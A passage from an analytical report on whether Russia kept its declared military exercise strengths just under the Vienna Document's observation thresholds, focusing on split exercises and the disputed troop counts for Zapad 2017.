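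Dividing a manoeuvre this way depends on the words "single operational command". The European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025) identifies this as the condition that lets governments structure exercises to avoid transparency. Norberg and Simpson point out that the phrase does not specify a level of command. They would not be surprised if the Russian ministry divided a strategic exercise into several operational commands, one for each participating army or even each division.

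Under the American reading of the phrase, the two commanders' forces count as one exercise of 14,200 troops if a general in Moscow gives both commanders their missions. But that reading needs a limit, because every Russian unit ultimately answers to the General Staff, and nobody thinks all the units training in Russia on a given day form a single exercise. Whether the forces form one exercise has to depend on who directed them during it, and inspectors can't establish that by counting tanks.

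Zapad 2013, which Russia and Belarus held together from 20 to 26 September 2013, shows how hard it can be to tell whether separate activities belong to one exercise. *Russia's Zapad 2013 Military Exercise* (Zdanavičius and Czekaj, 2015) reconstructs it from Russian and Belarusian sources. A field headquarters in Belarus, probably that of Russia's 20th Army, had operational control of the declared exercise. On the same dates, about 700 soldiers, apparently from a brigade of the 6th Army, trained with a matching scenario at Kamenka, near St Petersburg. Two sources within the brigade described its activity as part of Zapad 2013. The chief of the Russian General Staff and the Belarusian defence minister had overall control of Zapad. The soldiers at Kamenka were part of it if the General Staff was giving them missions, but not if it merely knew what they were doing.

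### Separate names

Paragraph 40 applies to an exercise that a state conducts as a "single activity". A state can give the parts of a manoeuvre different names and present each as a separate exercise.

In 2009 Russia held manoeuvres called Osen ("autumn"). According to *Zapad-2017* (2017), a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Moscow declined to declare them as one activity and instead presented three exercises: Zapad, Ladoga and Kavkaz. The Russian military did not hide the connection at home. In September 2009 General Skokov explained why the army was staging Osen 2009. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2009 Rehearses Countering a NATO Attack on Belarus* (2009), which reports his remarks, lists the same three exercises as parts of Osen.

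NATO's military staff came to a similar view of two of the exercises, Ladoga and Zapad. According to a leaked American cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, the staff told the allies in November 2009 that Ladoga had involved 15,000 Russian troops from 10 August to 29 September, and that Zapad had involved 11,000 Russians and 7,000 Belarusians from 8 to 29 September. They believed that Russia had run one scenario as a series of exercises, possibly to stay below the threshold for observers, and that the exercises had shared a command centre. A shared command centre would be the best evidence against Russia, because the Vienna Document's condition of a single operational command applies whatever the exercises are called. German experts nevertheless found no formal violation.

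By the staff's figures, Ladoga had 15,000 troops and Zapad 18,000. Each would have required observers, so dividing the manoeuvre in two would not have avoided this requirement. Unless enough of those troops were airmen or sailors, who don't count towards the threshold, Russia must have divided the exercises further or understated their size. Belarus gave the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation a briefing on Zapad that September, according to another cable on Scoop.

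### Separate services, districts and countries

The Vienna Document counts airborne troops, marines and coastal brigades as land forces, which count towards the thresholds, but Russia keeps them outside its army. The airborne troops are an independent arm with their own commander, and the marines and coastal brigades belong to the fleets. When the airborne command or a fleet holds its own exercise during a strategic exercise, the defence ministry can treat those soldiers as taking part in a separate exercise.

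In 2020, for example, some Russian paratroopers took part in Kavkaz 2020 in southern Russia while others were in Belarus for an exercise called Slavic Brotherhood. The commander of the airborne forces also went to Belarus. The Institute for the Study of War's *Warning* (2020) found that Slavic Brotherhood was originally due to end before Kavkaz began, but that the organisers rescheduled and extended it so that the two overlapped. The change of dates suggests that somebody wanted the exercises to coincide, though it does not show that they had a common command. RUSI similarly complained that Russia left airborne divisions out of Zapad 2017.

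During Zapad 2013 the Northern Fleet, on the Kola Peninsula, held an exercise with up to 30 vessels and about 2,500 people, including parts of a mechanised brigade and a marine regiment. Helicopters landed 300 paratroopers to reinforce the coast. At the time the fleet belonged to the Western Military District, so the district's commander was above both the fleet and the army units in Zapad. In December 2014 Russia gave the fleet its own command, equal in rank to a district, so the lowest headquarters above both is now the General Staff.

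NATO argued in its magazine in December 2017 that this administrative divide had made it much easier for Russia to break up its western exercises. That describes the effect fairly, but it doesn't show that Russia reorganised the fleet for this purpose. The Vienna Document does not mention military districts, so troops in two districts count together if one headquarters directs them.

A national border can also divide an exercise. Officials said 10,400 Belarusian and 2,520 Russian troops took part in the Belarusian part of Zapad 2013, a total of 12,920, which is 80 short of the 13,000 threshold for observers. Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan sent between 300 and 600 more, which would bring the total above the threshold unless enough of the participants were airmen, who do not count towards it. These four countries' units trained mainly in a parallel exercise in eastern Belarus,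 which had a separate name, Cooperation 2013.

Some sources counted a further 9,400 Russian troops in Russia. Adding the 2,520 in Belarus gives 11,920, which is probably how later tables arrived at that strength for Zapad 2013. The figure would then include the Russians in both countries but not the Belarusians, although the Vienna Document counts all nationalities together. With the Belarusians, the total is 22,320.

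### Separate dates

An exercise is notifiable if it reaches a threshold "at any time during the activity", so its size can depend on which days a state counts as part of it. Norberg and Simpson divide a Russian strategic exercise into phases spanning most of a year. Staffs start preparing in the spring. Troops assemble over the four to six weeks before the main event and go home after it. The main event lasts about a week in September, and the publicly announced dates normally cover only that week.

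Russia notified the OSCE of Zapad 2013 on 8 August, 43 days before the declared start on 20 September and one day before the deadline. But units had begun to move from Russia into Belarus by 9 September, and some trained there before the 20th. In American practice an exercise starts with the deployment, which would have made the notice due by 29 July. The ten-day delay did little harm in itself, but troops who train before the declared start or after the declared end may be missing from the declared strength, which matters more.

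In *Beyond Zapad 2017* (2017), Litzenberger, who was the second-ranking American diplomat at NATO from 2014 to 2017, calls early starts and late finishes routine. Kavkaz 2016 fits his claim about early starts. The declared exercise ran from 5 to 10 September, but Gerasimov later described a sequence that had begun in February (TASS, *Southwestern 'strategic direction' remains Russian military's priority*, 2016). After an alert that month, the army held two large staff exercises in March and July, twelve logistics drills in August and a surprise inspection in the week before the main exercise.

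In its *Comment of the MFA of Ukraine on Russia's large-scale military exercises* (2016), Ukraine's Foreign Ministry called that inspection the first phase of Kavkaz 2016. It estimated that Russia had used the inspection to gather about 100,000 soldiers in the south-west, 41,000 of them near Ukraine's borders. Ukraine was at war with Russian-backed forces and had reason to give a high figure. Gerasimov's account of the timing, however, largely matches Ukraine's.

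Troops can also stay on after an exercise. Kavkaz 2008 officially involved 8,000 people and ended on 2 August. According to NATO, the troops remained on the Georgian border, and five days later a force of about 40,000 began operations in Georgia.

### Counting only part of the participants

When Kavkaz 2016 began, the Russian defence ministry announced that "about 12,500 troops" were taking part, according to UNIAN's *Russia begins strategic exercise in Southern Military District* (2016). On 9 September, the day before the exercise ended, Gerasimov told journalists that more than 120,000 people had taken part at various stages in the Southern, Central and Western districts, TASS (2016) reported. But he said that no more than 12,500 troops had been involved in the Southern district at any one time, "which does not contradict the Vienna Document".

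Gerasimov's explanation has some basis in the Vienna Document. The thresholds apply to the largest force in the field at any one time, so a state that trains 8,000 soldiers, sends them home and then trains 8,000 others does not count as having held an exercise of 16,000.

Gerasimov's limit is hard to reconcile with the total of 125,000 troops that Shoigu gave ten days later. To rotate that many through a six-day exercise in groups of 12,500, the army would have needed ten groups, each staying for a little over 14 hours, and no army trains like that. Both figures can be true only if most of the 125,000 took part before 5 September or in other districts. If they were in other districts, Gerasimov's limit is the wrong one, because the Western district is also in the zone of application, and troops there would count if they exercised under the same command as those in the south.

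Gerasimov gave journalists another explanation, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Strategic War Game Zapad 2017 Has Begun* (2017). He said the 12,500 were the servicemen who had fired live ammunition on designated ranges. This count differs from the largest number present at one time, and it has no basis in the Vienna Document, which counts support troops whether or not they fire.

RUSI, by contrast, overstates the size of Kavkaz 2016 when it compares a figure of 222,000 with the threshold of 13,000. That figure combines the 125,000 troops and 97,000 civilian personnel that Shoigu listed on 19 September (TASS, *Defense minister says nearly 100,000 civilians took part in Caucasus-2016 drills*, 2016), but civilians do not count towards the threshold. (Eurasia Daily Monitor gives 93,000 civilians and a total of 223,000, which is inconsistent with 125,000 troops.) Even the 125,000 must include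 sailors, airmen and people east of the Urals, since the exercise took place at 14 training grounds and on two seas. Nobody has published a count of the land troops alone. About one in ten of the 125,000 would have been enough to require observers, if they were land troops in the field under one command at the same time.

### Declared strengths east and west of the Urals

If Russia sizes or describes its exercises to avoid observers, the troop numbers it declares should be lower where the Vienna Document applies. The table combines figures from Norberg and Simpson with NATO's, which go back to 2008.

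| Year | Exercise | Declared strength | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Kavkaz (south-west) | 8,000 | 15,000 in later Russian sources, according to RUSI; 40,000 (NATO) |
| 2009 | Zapad (west) | 11,900 | 13,000 (NATO); 18,000 (NATO's military staff) |
| 2010 | Vostok (east) | 20,000 | None |
| 2011 | Tsentr (centre) | 12,000 | 12,000 (NATO) |
| 2012 | Kavkaz (south-west) | 8,000 | None |
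| 2013 | Zapad (west) | 11,920 | From 22,000 to 90,000 |
| 2014 | Vostok (east) | 155,000 | NATO treats this as an estimate and 100,000 as the announced figure |
| 2015 | Tsentr (centre) | 95,000 | 100,000 to 160,000 (NATO) |
| 2016 | Kavkaz (south-west) | 12,500 | 125,000 troops, according to Shoigu |
| 2017 | Zapad (west) | 12,700 | Disputed |
| 2018 | Vostok (east) | 300,000 | None |
| 2019 | Tsentr (centre) | 128,000 | None |
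| 2020 | Kavkaz (south-west) | 79,500 | None |

All six western and south-western exercises from 2008 to 2017 had declared strengths between 8,000 and 12,700 troops. Two were 1,000 below the notification threshold of 9,000, and the other four were 300 to 1,100 below the threshold of 13,000 for inviting observers. Of the four exercises held further east in those years, only Tsentr 2011 had a declared strength below 13,000.

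Economists call a pile-up just below a threshold bunching. If a tax rises sharply at an income of 50,000, and many people report 49,900 but hardly anyone reports 50,100, the tax has probably affected what they earn or what they report. The same reasoning should apply to exercises, because an army that chose its troop numbers for training reasons alone would have no reason to stop repeatedly just short of 13,000.

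By a rough calculation, the difference between west and east would have a 1 in 30 chance of arising if location made no difference to declared size. Of the ten strategic exercises from 2008 to 2017, seven had declared strengths below 13,000, including all six held in the west. There are 210 ways to choose six exercises from the ten, and only seven of those choices consist entirely of exercises below 13,000. The result is an indication and not proof, because the sample is tiny and the years are not independent of one another. The calculation also ignores how close the western figures come to the thresholds, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

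Litzenberger makes the much broader claim, which he attributes to NATO officials, that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops. This evidence is second-hand and the declarations are not public, but the western half of the table is consistent with it. Two of his three examples are weak, because Vostok 2014 took place in the Far East, outside the zone where Russia had to declare exercises, and much of Tsentr 2015 may have been outside it too. The claim also means less for the early years than it seems to, because Russia revived its yearly strategic exercises only in 2008 and its army had little money for large manoeuvres in the 1990s. American-led forces have exceeded the threshold and admitted observers, as at Saber Guardian 2017, which involved some 25,000 troops.

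Kavkaz 2020 does not fit the pattern. The ministry openly announced it as an exercise of more than 80,000 people over six days, according to The National Interest's *Russian Military Kavkaz-2020 War Games* (2020), and later gave a total of 79,500. That public total covered all services, so Russia could still have declared far fewer land troops to the OSCE. The equipment count supports this possibility, since the ministry reported only 930 pieces, against 36,000 for Vostok 2018. A force can have 299 tanks, 499 armoured combat vehicles and 249 artillery pieces, or 1,047 in all, without reaching any of the equipment thresholds for observers, so Kavkaz 2020 may have stayed below them despite its 79,500 people.

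### What weakens the comparison

Like the ministry's figures for surprise inspections, the declared totals cover all services. A western exercise with a declared strength of 12,500 may have included 10,000 land troops or fewer. In that case, Russia could have announced a total of 15,000 without having to invite observers. It kept even the public total under 13,000, which suggests that it wanted a number that would look compliant at first sight.

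The eastern figures may be too high. Russia has no notification thresholds to stay below east of the Urals, and the ministry emphasised the size of Vostok 2018. Its main event, at the Tsugol training ground near the Mongolian border, involved up to 25,000 Russian soldiers on an area of 36 by 24 kilometres. Norberg and Simpson doubt that all the forces on the ministry's map were fully present, and suspect that a battalion often stood in for a brigade. They also think that the totals for strategic exercises include people in support and command posts far from the field. If the ministry had counted Vostok 2018 as it counted Kavkaz 2016, by the largest number in one place at one time, it might have announced about 25,000, which is twice the Kavkaz figure rather than 24 times.

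The Central Military District extends to both sides of the Urals, so part of it lies inside the Vienna Document's zone, although NATO treats the district as outside. The zone also includes the Central Asian participating States, and parts of Tsentr 2019 took place in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Some of the 128,000 people in that exercise were therefore inside the zone, and a host State would have had to announce any part on its territory that reached a threshold.

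The early exercises were small everywhere. Norberg and Simpson attribute this to the military reform that began in 2008. The army was still learning how its new units worked, so it made sense to test headquarters before adding large numbers of troops, and it may not have had enough sufficiently trained troops to add. The contrast between west and east is much sharper from 2013 on, when three western exercises had declared strengths of about 12,000 to 13,000 and the two others had 95,000 and 155,000. That is only five exercises, but the reform is a weaker explanation for small numbers in these years than in the earlier ones.

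### Small exercises, split exercises and false figures

Bunching shows that a threshold has influenced the numbers, but not how. Russia may really have kept its western exercises small, in which case the Vienna Document worked roughly as intended. It may have split large exercises and reported one part accurately, or split them and reported a false number for that part. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart with different kinds of evidence.

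| Evidence | If Russia kept the exercise small | If Russia split it | If the figure was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head count at the declared site | Matches the declaration | Matches the declaration | Exceeds it |
| Activity at other sites | Normal for the season | High, with a shared scenario or headquarters | Could be either |
| Russian totals published afterwards | About the same | Much higher, across several sites | Higher for the same site |

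Inspectors at a declared site can detect a false figure, but they can't tell a small exercise from one part of a larger one, because in both cases they find what the host declared. To tell the difference, other governments need to know what is happening elsewhere and who is in command. They also need to compare the activity with its normal level, since Russian units train every September whether or not a strategic exercise is nearby. The Institute for the Study of War made such a comparison in 2020, when it noticed unusually high activity in the Western Military District although that year's strategic exercise was in the south.

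Kavkaz 2012 may really have been small. Neither NATO nor Norberg and Simpson give an estimate higher than the declared 8,000, and the exercises in the east had been modest in the two previous years. Norberg and Simpson reject this explanation for later exercises. The armed forces had about 900,000 personnel throughout, and the units in the west needed as much training as those in the east, so it would be strange to rehearse a major war on a much smaller scale in half of all years. They conclude that a strategic exercise always involves hundreds of thousands of people. The argument about training needs is persuasive, but they infer the conclusion from the ministry's flawed totals for the eastern exercises.

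Zapad 2013 fits the pattern of splitting best. Russian and Belarusian sources gave sizes for many of the parallel exercises, including 20,000 people in an interior ministry exercise, 2,500 with the Northern Fleet, 1,500 in the missile forces and about 1,200 at two army training grounds. Adding the 22,320 in the main exercise brings the total to about 47,500, even if nobody was counted twice. Western estimates of 70,000 to 90,000 must therefore include troops whom the open sources do not identify, and the figure of 70,000 came from people who spoke off the record. The total that counts under the Vienna Document is much lower, because it excludes the interior troops, sailors and missile crews. But the main exercise alone exceeded the threshold for observers by about 9,000 people, if one command directed it on both sides of the border.

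The most direct testimony that Russia gave a false figure concerns Kavkaz 2008. General Yuri Netkachev told a Russian newspaper at the time that the numbers were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting foreign observers. RUSI reports that official Russian sources later gave a figure of 15,000 troops instead of 8,000, which would have required both notification and observers if most of them were land troops. NATO's estimate of 40,000 is less useful because it equals the size of the force that NATO says went into Georgia, which may have included many soldiers who had not taken part in the exercise.

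Kavkaz 2016 is harder to classify. The ministry first announced about 12,500 troops without qualification, and Gerasimov added "at any one time" only as the exercise was ending. The figure was too low by a factor of ten if it meant everyone who took part, but it could have been correct if it meant only the land troops in the field under one command on the busiest day. Only observers or inspectors on the spot could have checked that narrower count.

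## Zapad 2017: the declared 12,700 troops and the rival counts

Russia and Belarus held Zapad 2017 from 14 to 20 September and declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have obliged them to invite observers from every participating State. Beforehand, officials in neighbouring countries forecast between 100,000 and 240,000. Most analysts who examined the evidence afterwards estimated 40,000 to 48,000. Much of the gap between those estimates and the declared figure depends on how many of Russia's other exercises that week are counted as part of Zapad.

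### What the two governments declared

The Russian Foreign Ministry gave the figures on 25 August, in a statement reproduced in TASS's *West-2017 military drills purely defensive* (2017). Belarus would contribute 7,200 troops and Russia 5,500, of whom 3,000 would be in Belarus. That put 10,200 troops in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. The exercise would involve about 250 tanks, 200 artillery pieces, 70 aircraft and up to ten ships. Four days later the Belarusian chief of staff, Oleg Belokonev, told BelTA (2017) that the part in Belarus would have about 140 tanks, 230 other armoured vehicles and up to 150 artillery pieces, leaving about 110 tanks and 50 artillery pieces for the part in Russia.

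Belarus had to announce the exercise because it was hosting more than 9,000 troops. Belokonev said Belarus had informed the other States on 2 August, 43 days before the start and one day before the deadline. It had first told them about the exercise in late 2016, according to Interfax (2017).

According to NATO's magazine, Russia sent no notification on the ground that too few of the troops would be on Russian territory. The part of the exercise in Russia involved 2,500 troops and 110 tanks, far below the notification thresholds. Russia's whole contingent of 5,500 was also too small to require it to notify as a visiting state. This reasoning splits the exercise at the border, although both governments gave it one name and one total. Counted as a single exercise, Zapad had enough troops to require notification and about as many tanks as the threshold of 250. It was still below the observation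 thresholds, so on the declared figures neither government had to invite observers.

Eurasia Daily Monitor reports that Moscow officially informed the OSCE of the 12,700 troops. But the 140 tanks, 150 guns and rocket launchers and 40 aircraft it lists are the figures for Belarus alone, so it probably mistook the Belarusian notification for a Russian one.

Sources also disagree about the split between Russian and Belarusian troops. NATO's magazine reports only 2,000 Russians in Belarus, which would require 8,200 Belarusians to reach the total there. According to the Estonian Ministry of Defence (2017), Russia told the NATO-Russia Council to expect 7,000 Belarusians and 5,200 Russians, or 12,200 in all. The closing figures from Belarus support the Foreign Ministry's version. Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017*, cites a Belarusian briefing on the penultimate day that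 gave 10,175 troops in Belarus, about 3,100 of them Russian. None of these differences would take the exercise across a threshold.

The declared equipment figures don't quite add up. The two governments announced up to 680 pieces in total, including 250 tanks and 200 artillery pieces. That leaves 230, which is exactly the number of other armoured vehicles in Belarus, so the troops in Russia would have had none, although RUSI puts their share at 200. The discrepancy suggests that the published figures were not a careful inventory, but it did not affect any obligation under the Vienna Document, because another 200 would have brought the number of these vehicles to 430, still below the threshold of 500.

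### Forecasts from 65,000 to 240,000

The Lithuanian defence minister, Raimundas Karoblis, said in June that his government expected 100,000 Russian troops, according to RFE/RL's *Belarus Invites Observers To Monitor 'Zapad 2017' Exercises, But NATO Critical* (2017). The Polish General Staff, the German defence minister and NATO's secretary general gave the same number, but Giles found no visible evidence for it. Estonia also said up to 100,000, but explicitly included exercises running in parallel with Zapad. Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council gave a figure of between 230,000 and 240,000 troops with more than 10,000 heavy weapons, according to Wilk's *The Zapad-2017 exercises* (2017).

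The figure of 100,000 may have come from Russia itself. In *Zapad-2017: What Did These Military Exercises Reveal?* (2017), published by the Estonian think tank ICDS, Estonian member of parliament Ants Laaneots writes that Russian media reported the figure several times that spring and summer, citing the Russian Defence Ministry.

The other source of alarm was a railway order. In late 2016 it emerged that the Russian ministry wanted 4,162 wagons for military transport to and from Belarus in 2017, compared with 50 in 2016 and 125 in 2015. Journalists calculated that these could carry up to 30,000 soldiers. Laaneots allowed for return journeys and estimated a reinforced division of 14,000 to 15,000. Wilk points out that the order covered all the joint exercises from January to November, but Russia made this clear only in August, after the wagons had been in the news for nine months.

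Just before the exercise began, Igor Sutyagin of RUSI published a forecast of 65,000 to 70,000 troops and, unlike the ministers, explained his method. He looked for units whose tanks, armoured vehicles and guns added up to the declared equipment. In Belarus, a Belarusian motor-rifle brigade, a Russian tank brigade, an artillery battalion and some support troops matched it well, and had about 10,000 people in total. In Russia, the best match was a tank regiment, a motor-rifle regiment and a reconnaissance battalion, which at full strength have 4,700 people rather than the declared 2,500. Sutyagin concluded that at least 14,900 troops were openly taking part, 1,900 more than the threshold for observers.

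He then added troops whom Russia had not declared. He had evidence that the whole 4th Guards Tank Division, with 9,600 people, was going to Belarus, and he calculated that the railway order left room for up to 5,000 more. He counted another 41,000 from the airborne forces and the land units of the Baltic and Northern Fleets. For these, Sutyagin relied on public statements by senior officers and officials, as he explained in a second RUSI commentary. The airborne commander had announced that three of his divisions would take part. The commander of the Baltic Fleet expected all its land, air and sea forces to be involved eventually, and the Belarusian defence minister described an exercise area stretching to the Kola Peninsula.

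The weakness of this method is that a division can "take part" by sending one battalion. Sutyagin's post-exercise paper for RUSI, *Formations and Units involved in 'Zapad-2017' Russian-Belarussian strategic exercises*, lists the units that actually appeared. The table compares his forecasts for the troops in Russia with totals added up from that list.

| Force | Forecast | Listed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
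| Units openly taking part in Russia | 4,700 | About 1,200 |
| Airborne troops | 19,000 to 20,000 | About 2,850 |
| Land units of the Baltic Fleet | 11,700 | About 1,600 |
| Army corps of the Northern Fleet | 9,800 | About 1,600 |

The number of undeclared troops had fallen from 41,000 to about 6,000. The 4th Guards Tank Division had sent a battalion group, some artillery and its reconnaissance battalion to Belarus.

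Wilk, an analyst at the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, came closest. Two weeks before the exercise, he judged the official figures far more accurate than the forecasts, partly because the training grounds named for Zapad could not hold many more people. He also correctly expected the airborne troops to appear in battalion groups. But he thought Russia had deliberately lowered its figure to below 13,000.

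### The counts afterwards

On 2 October Lieutenant General Ben Hodges, who commanded the US Army in Europe, told reporters his guess was that "over 40,000" people had probably taken part in the exercise, according to Infotel (2017). Sutyagin's list, published four days later, came to about 48,000, of whom about 23,000 had exercised in the areas officially set aside for Zapad.

The American analyst Michael Kofman, who had followed the exercise day by day, put the number of troops at around 45,000 in an article for the European Leadership Network (2017). In *What actually happened during Zapad 2017*, Kofman (2017) says he and Sutyagin differ mainly over troops in the Far East and abroad. Leaving out 3,000 soldiers on the Pacific island of Sakhalin is enough to account for the difference between their totals.

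NATO's figures stayed higher. *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games* (Nordwall, 2017) reported that in late October NATO still contended that nearly 100,000 troops had exercised between the Arctic and eastern Ukraine. The article in NATO's magazine that December gave 60,000 to 70,000, including about 12,000 in Belarus, and attributed the estimate to unnamed foreign analysts. The range is close to Sutyagin's forecast, which he had replaced with a much lower count two months earlier.

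| Date in 2017 | Source | People | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Lithuanian defence minister | 100,000 | No published method |
| August | Ukraine's security council | 230,000 to 240,000 | No published method |
| September | RUSI | 65,000 to 70,000 | Equipment, full unit strengths, rail wagons |
| 2 October | General Hodges | Over 40,000 | "My guess" |
| 6 October | RUSI | 48,000 | Units named in open sources, across Russia and Belarus |
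| October to December | Kofman | About 45,000 | Daily monitoring, without the Far East |
| 26 October | NATO, in Nordwall | Nearly 100,000 | No published method |
| December | NATO | 60,000 to 70,000 | Unnamed foreign analysts |

The three October estimates are close, at 40,000 to 48,000, but they are not three independent counts. Hodges offered no method, and Kofman discusses both of the other figures when he explains his own. Readers can check only Sutyagin's estimate unit by unit.

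### The training grounds that Russia had named

Most of the argument has been about the undeclared exercises. Sutyagin's list can also be used to test the declaration, by counting only the people at the places where Russia had said Zapad would happen.

Russia had named three ranges on its territory: Luzhsky, south of St Petersburg; Strugi Krasnye, near Pskov; and Pravdinsky, in Kaliningrad. Sutyagin's figures come to about 4,500 people at the first, 1,650 at the second and 1,000 at the third. That is roughly 7,100, nearly three times the declared 2,500. With the 10,175 troops in Belarus, the total is about 17,300. (His figure of 23,000 for the official areas must also include people nearby, such as ships' crews in the Baltic.)

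If those numbers are right and one headquarters directed both parts, Zapad 2017 required observers even without counting any parallel exercises. But Sutyagin estimated each unit's strength from its type, without a head count. Some of the people in Belarus served at air bases and so would not count toward the threshold, and not everyone was necessarily in the field on the same day. Still, these uncertainties would have to account for more than 4,300 people for the exercise to fall below 13,000.

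Other people who looked at the official part found the declaration believable. Nicholas Myers, an analyst of the Russian and Belarusian armed forces, wrote in *The Other Russian Military Exercises of Fall 2017*, published by The National Interest, that 12,700 was probably true of the exercises carrying the Zapad label. Lieutenant Colonel Thomas Möller, a Swedish officer who spent six days observing in Belarus, told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle in *Zapad-2017: 'Normal military business'* (2017) that he believed the Belarusian verification agency. But he had seen none of the ranges in Russia, and he added that no observer could tell 12,700 people from 13,061.

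Möller compared the declaration with one Sweden had just made for Aurora 17, its own large exercise that month. Sweden had reported about 12,400 troops, leaving out its navy and air force. Swedish media gave 19,000 to 20,000 participants, and IAI's *Dealing with the Russian Bear* gives about 21,000. A country can therefore have innocent reasons for declaring just under 13,000 troops for a much larger exercise. But Russia did not offer this explanation for Zapad. Its public total was also 12,700, so there was no larger official figure from which sailors and airmen could have been subtracted.

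### Which parallel exercises belonged to Zapad

Myers counted at least 261 exercises reported by Russia's Defence Ministry in September 2017. Counting every participant in Russia and Belarus, including people who took part more than once, gives a total of nearly 150,000. Myers thinks many of these exercises had nothing to do with Zapad, and that those sharing its dates and scenario bring the number to about 40,000.

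Some of the best evidence that the exercise was larger than declared comes from Russian officers. Before it began, the airborne and Baltic Fleet commanders named forces of their own that the declaration left out. Oleg Salyukov, the commander of the Russian army, was less specific. He told TASS afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise", which had taken place on many ranges. NATO quotes this as almost an admission, and it may be one, but Salyukov did not list the ranges. He could have meant the declared exercise, which officially used nine ranges, six of them in Belarus, and visitors saw only some of the nine.

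The most important test under the Vienna Document is whether a single operational command directed these forces. According to Kofman, the General Staff worked in the second half of the week to set up one battle space 600 kilometres wide under a single joint command. A front that wide would reach from central Belarus to the ranges south of St Petersburg, which supports counting the two halves of the declared exercise together, along with other units in that strip. It could not also include the Northern Fleet's troops on the Kola Peninsula, more than 1,500 kilometres from Minsk, or the marines in Crimea.

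Including the other drills in the count requires treating the General Staff in Moscow as their common command. Giles notes that Russia is proud of its new National Defence Control Centre, which lets it exercise operational command centrally. Strictly speaking, he argues, this should make every future Russian exercise subject to the transparency rules, though it would also group together drills that have nothing else in common.

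A shared scenario is weaker evidence than a shared command, but it helps identify exercises that were likely part of Zapad. Myers points to the Northern Fleet, which practised stopping cruise missiles and preventing enemy landings near its submarine bases, as a war in Belarus might require. Russian forces used stand-off missiles in exercises only five times that September and October, and three of those were in the week of Zapad, two in the Baltic as part of the official exercise and one in the Barents Sea. NATO's spokeswoman, Oana Lungescu, went further and said that all the activities across Russia "constituted a single strategic exercise".

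Kofman is more careful about what he attributes to Zapad. Russian units had annual checks and other drills due in September anyway, and he considers it debatable which were part of Zapad and which merely coincided with it. He doubts, for example, that two intercontinental missile tests that month were part of it, since Russia held its annual nuclear exercise later in the autumn. Giles warns against calling everything within the right dates Zapad. If Russia treated NATO's calendar the same way, it would count many small, unrelated exercises as one enormous one.

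Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, made the same complaint in October, saying that NATO countries were counting all the military activity in Russia as part of Zapad. This is a fair objection to the figure of nearly 100,000, which is hard to reach without including much of what Myers leaves out. It is also a partly fair objection to Sutyagin's 48,000. He includes gunners in Abkhazia, a brigade on Sakhalin and up to 10,000 artillerymen in four Russian provinces, without explaining what connected them to Zapad apart from the date.

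The Vienna Document would exclude many of the people on that list in any case. About 4,800 were ships' crews. Another 6,800 were on Sakhalin, in Khabarovsk or at a range on the eastern side of the Urals, all outside the zone of application. Without these two groups the total falls to about 36,000, and also excluding air defence units and other airmen would bring it nearer 30,000. That is still more than twice the observation threshold, but the troops count together only if one command directed all of them, which nobody has shown.

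Grushko's objection does not apply to the smaller claim that Zapad had more than 13,000 land troops between Belarus and St Petersburg. For that to be true, the exercise needed only a few thousand people beyond the declared number, and the evidence of a joint command covers that area. Kofman also holds Russia responsible for the uncertainty. He wrote for the European Leadership Network that the unclear boundaries of such exercises are deliberate and help the General Staff avoid its commitments under the Vienna Document. If he is right, it makes little sense to resolve every doubt in Russia's favour.

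Petraitis (2018), a Lithuanian defence official, defines the limits of the exercise in time as well as space. *The Anatomy of Zapad-2017* argues that Russia rehearsed a single war plan over several months, hidden among ordinary training. In his account, Russia rehearsed the sudden attack in early July, with more than 14,000 soldiers in a series of separately announced drills, and the defence of the captured ground in August. He considers the official week in September closer to a show for visitors.

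He documents the July and August drills in detail, and many of them do fit together. But he links them by matching their timing and content to a plan he reconstructed from earlier exercises. An army that trains all summer will practise both attack and defence, so its drills could match such a plan without being part of it. He even counts a real missile strike by Russian bombers in Syria as part of the July attack. He is stricter about forces from Russia's other regional commands, and concedes that he lacked the evidence to assign them to the plan.

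### Visitors' days in place of observation

Russia and Belarus voluntarily let foreigners watch parts of Zapad 2017. Belarus invited seven nearby states (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine) to send two observers each. It also invited about 90 officials and attachés to a shorter programme for "distinguished visitors". Russia invited foreign defence ministries and attachés to the final stage at the Luzhsky range, according to BelTA's *Russian Defense Ministry* (2017).

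A full observation under the Vienna Document could have brought up to 112 observers to Zapad instead of 14. A NATO official told RFE/RL that a proper observation also includes briefings on the scenario and its progress, conversations with individual soldiers and flights over the exercise. The official also complained that neither Russia nor Belarus had applied the document's transparency measures, which was unfair to Belarus because it had given notice of the exercise on time.

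Möller's account shows how close the longer Belarusian programme came to this standard. He arrived on 16 September, the third day of the exercise, and saw a different range on each of the last four days: bombing runs, artillery and tank fire, air defence, and a large finale attended by President Alexander Lukashenko. He felt that his questions were answered openly. He could talk to officers as much as he liked but hardly at all to soldiers, who were in their vehicles and had driven five kilometres away by the time each display ended. The hosts set the timetable, as the Vienna Document allows.

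The distinguished visitors saw much less. *Witness to ZAPAD* (2017), published by the US Helsinki Commission, a government agency that monitors OSCE commitments, gives a staff member's account of the programme. Guests had a briefing on 19 September and watched a live-fire demonstration at the Borisov range the next day, together with a large group of journalists. He thought the information useful and the demonstration impressive, but had little chance to judge the scale of the exercise. Another guest, Robin Mossinkoff of the OSCE, was more positive, and called what Belarus had shown him a "perfect example of transparency", according to the Belarusian state news agency BelTA's *Belarus-Russia army exercise Zapad 2017 hailed as showpiece of transparency* (2017).

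Giles thinks foreigners had a better view of the Belarusian part of the exercise than ever before. Troop numbers there were also the least disputed, with estimates between 10,000 and 12,000. Estimates for the Russian part ranged from 2,500 to many times that. Russia let visitors attend one event there, under what NATO calls strictly controlled conditions, but presented this as equivalent to observation under the Vienna Document.

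Full observation might have settled the count at the three named ranges, where observers could hardly have mistaken 7,000 people for 2,500. It would have revealed nothing about the artillerymen near Voronezh or the brigade on Sakhalin.

### How secrecy fed the forecasts

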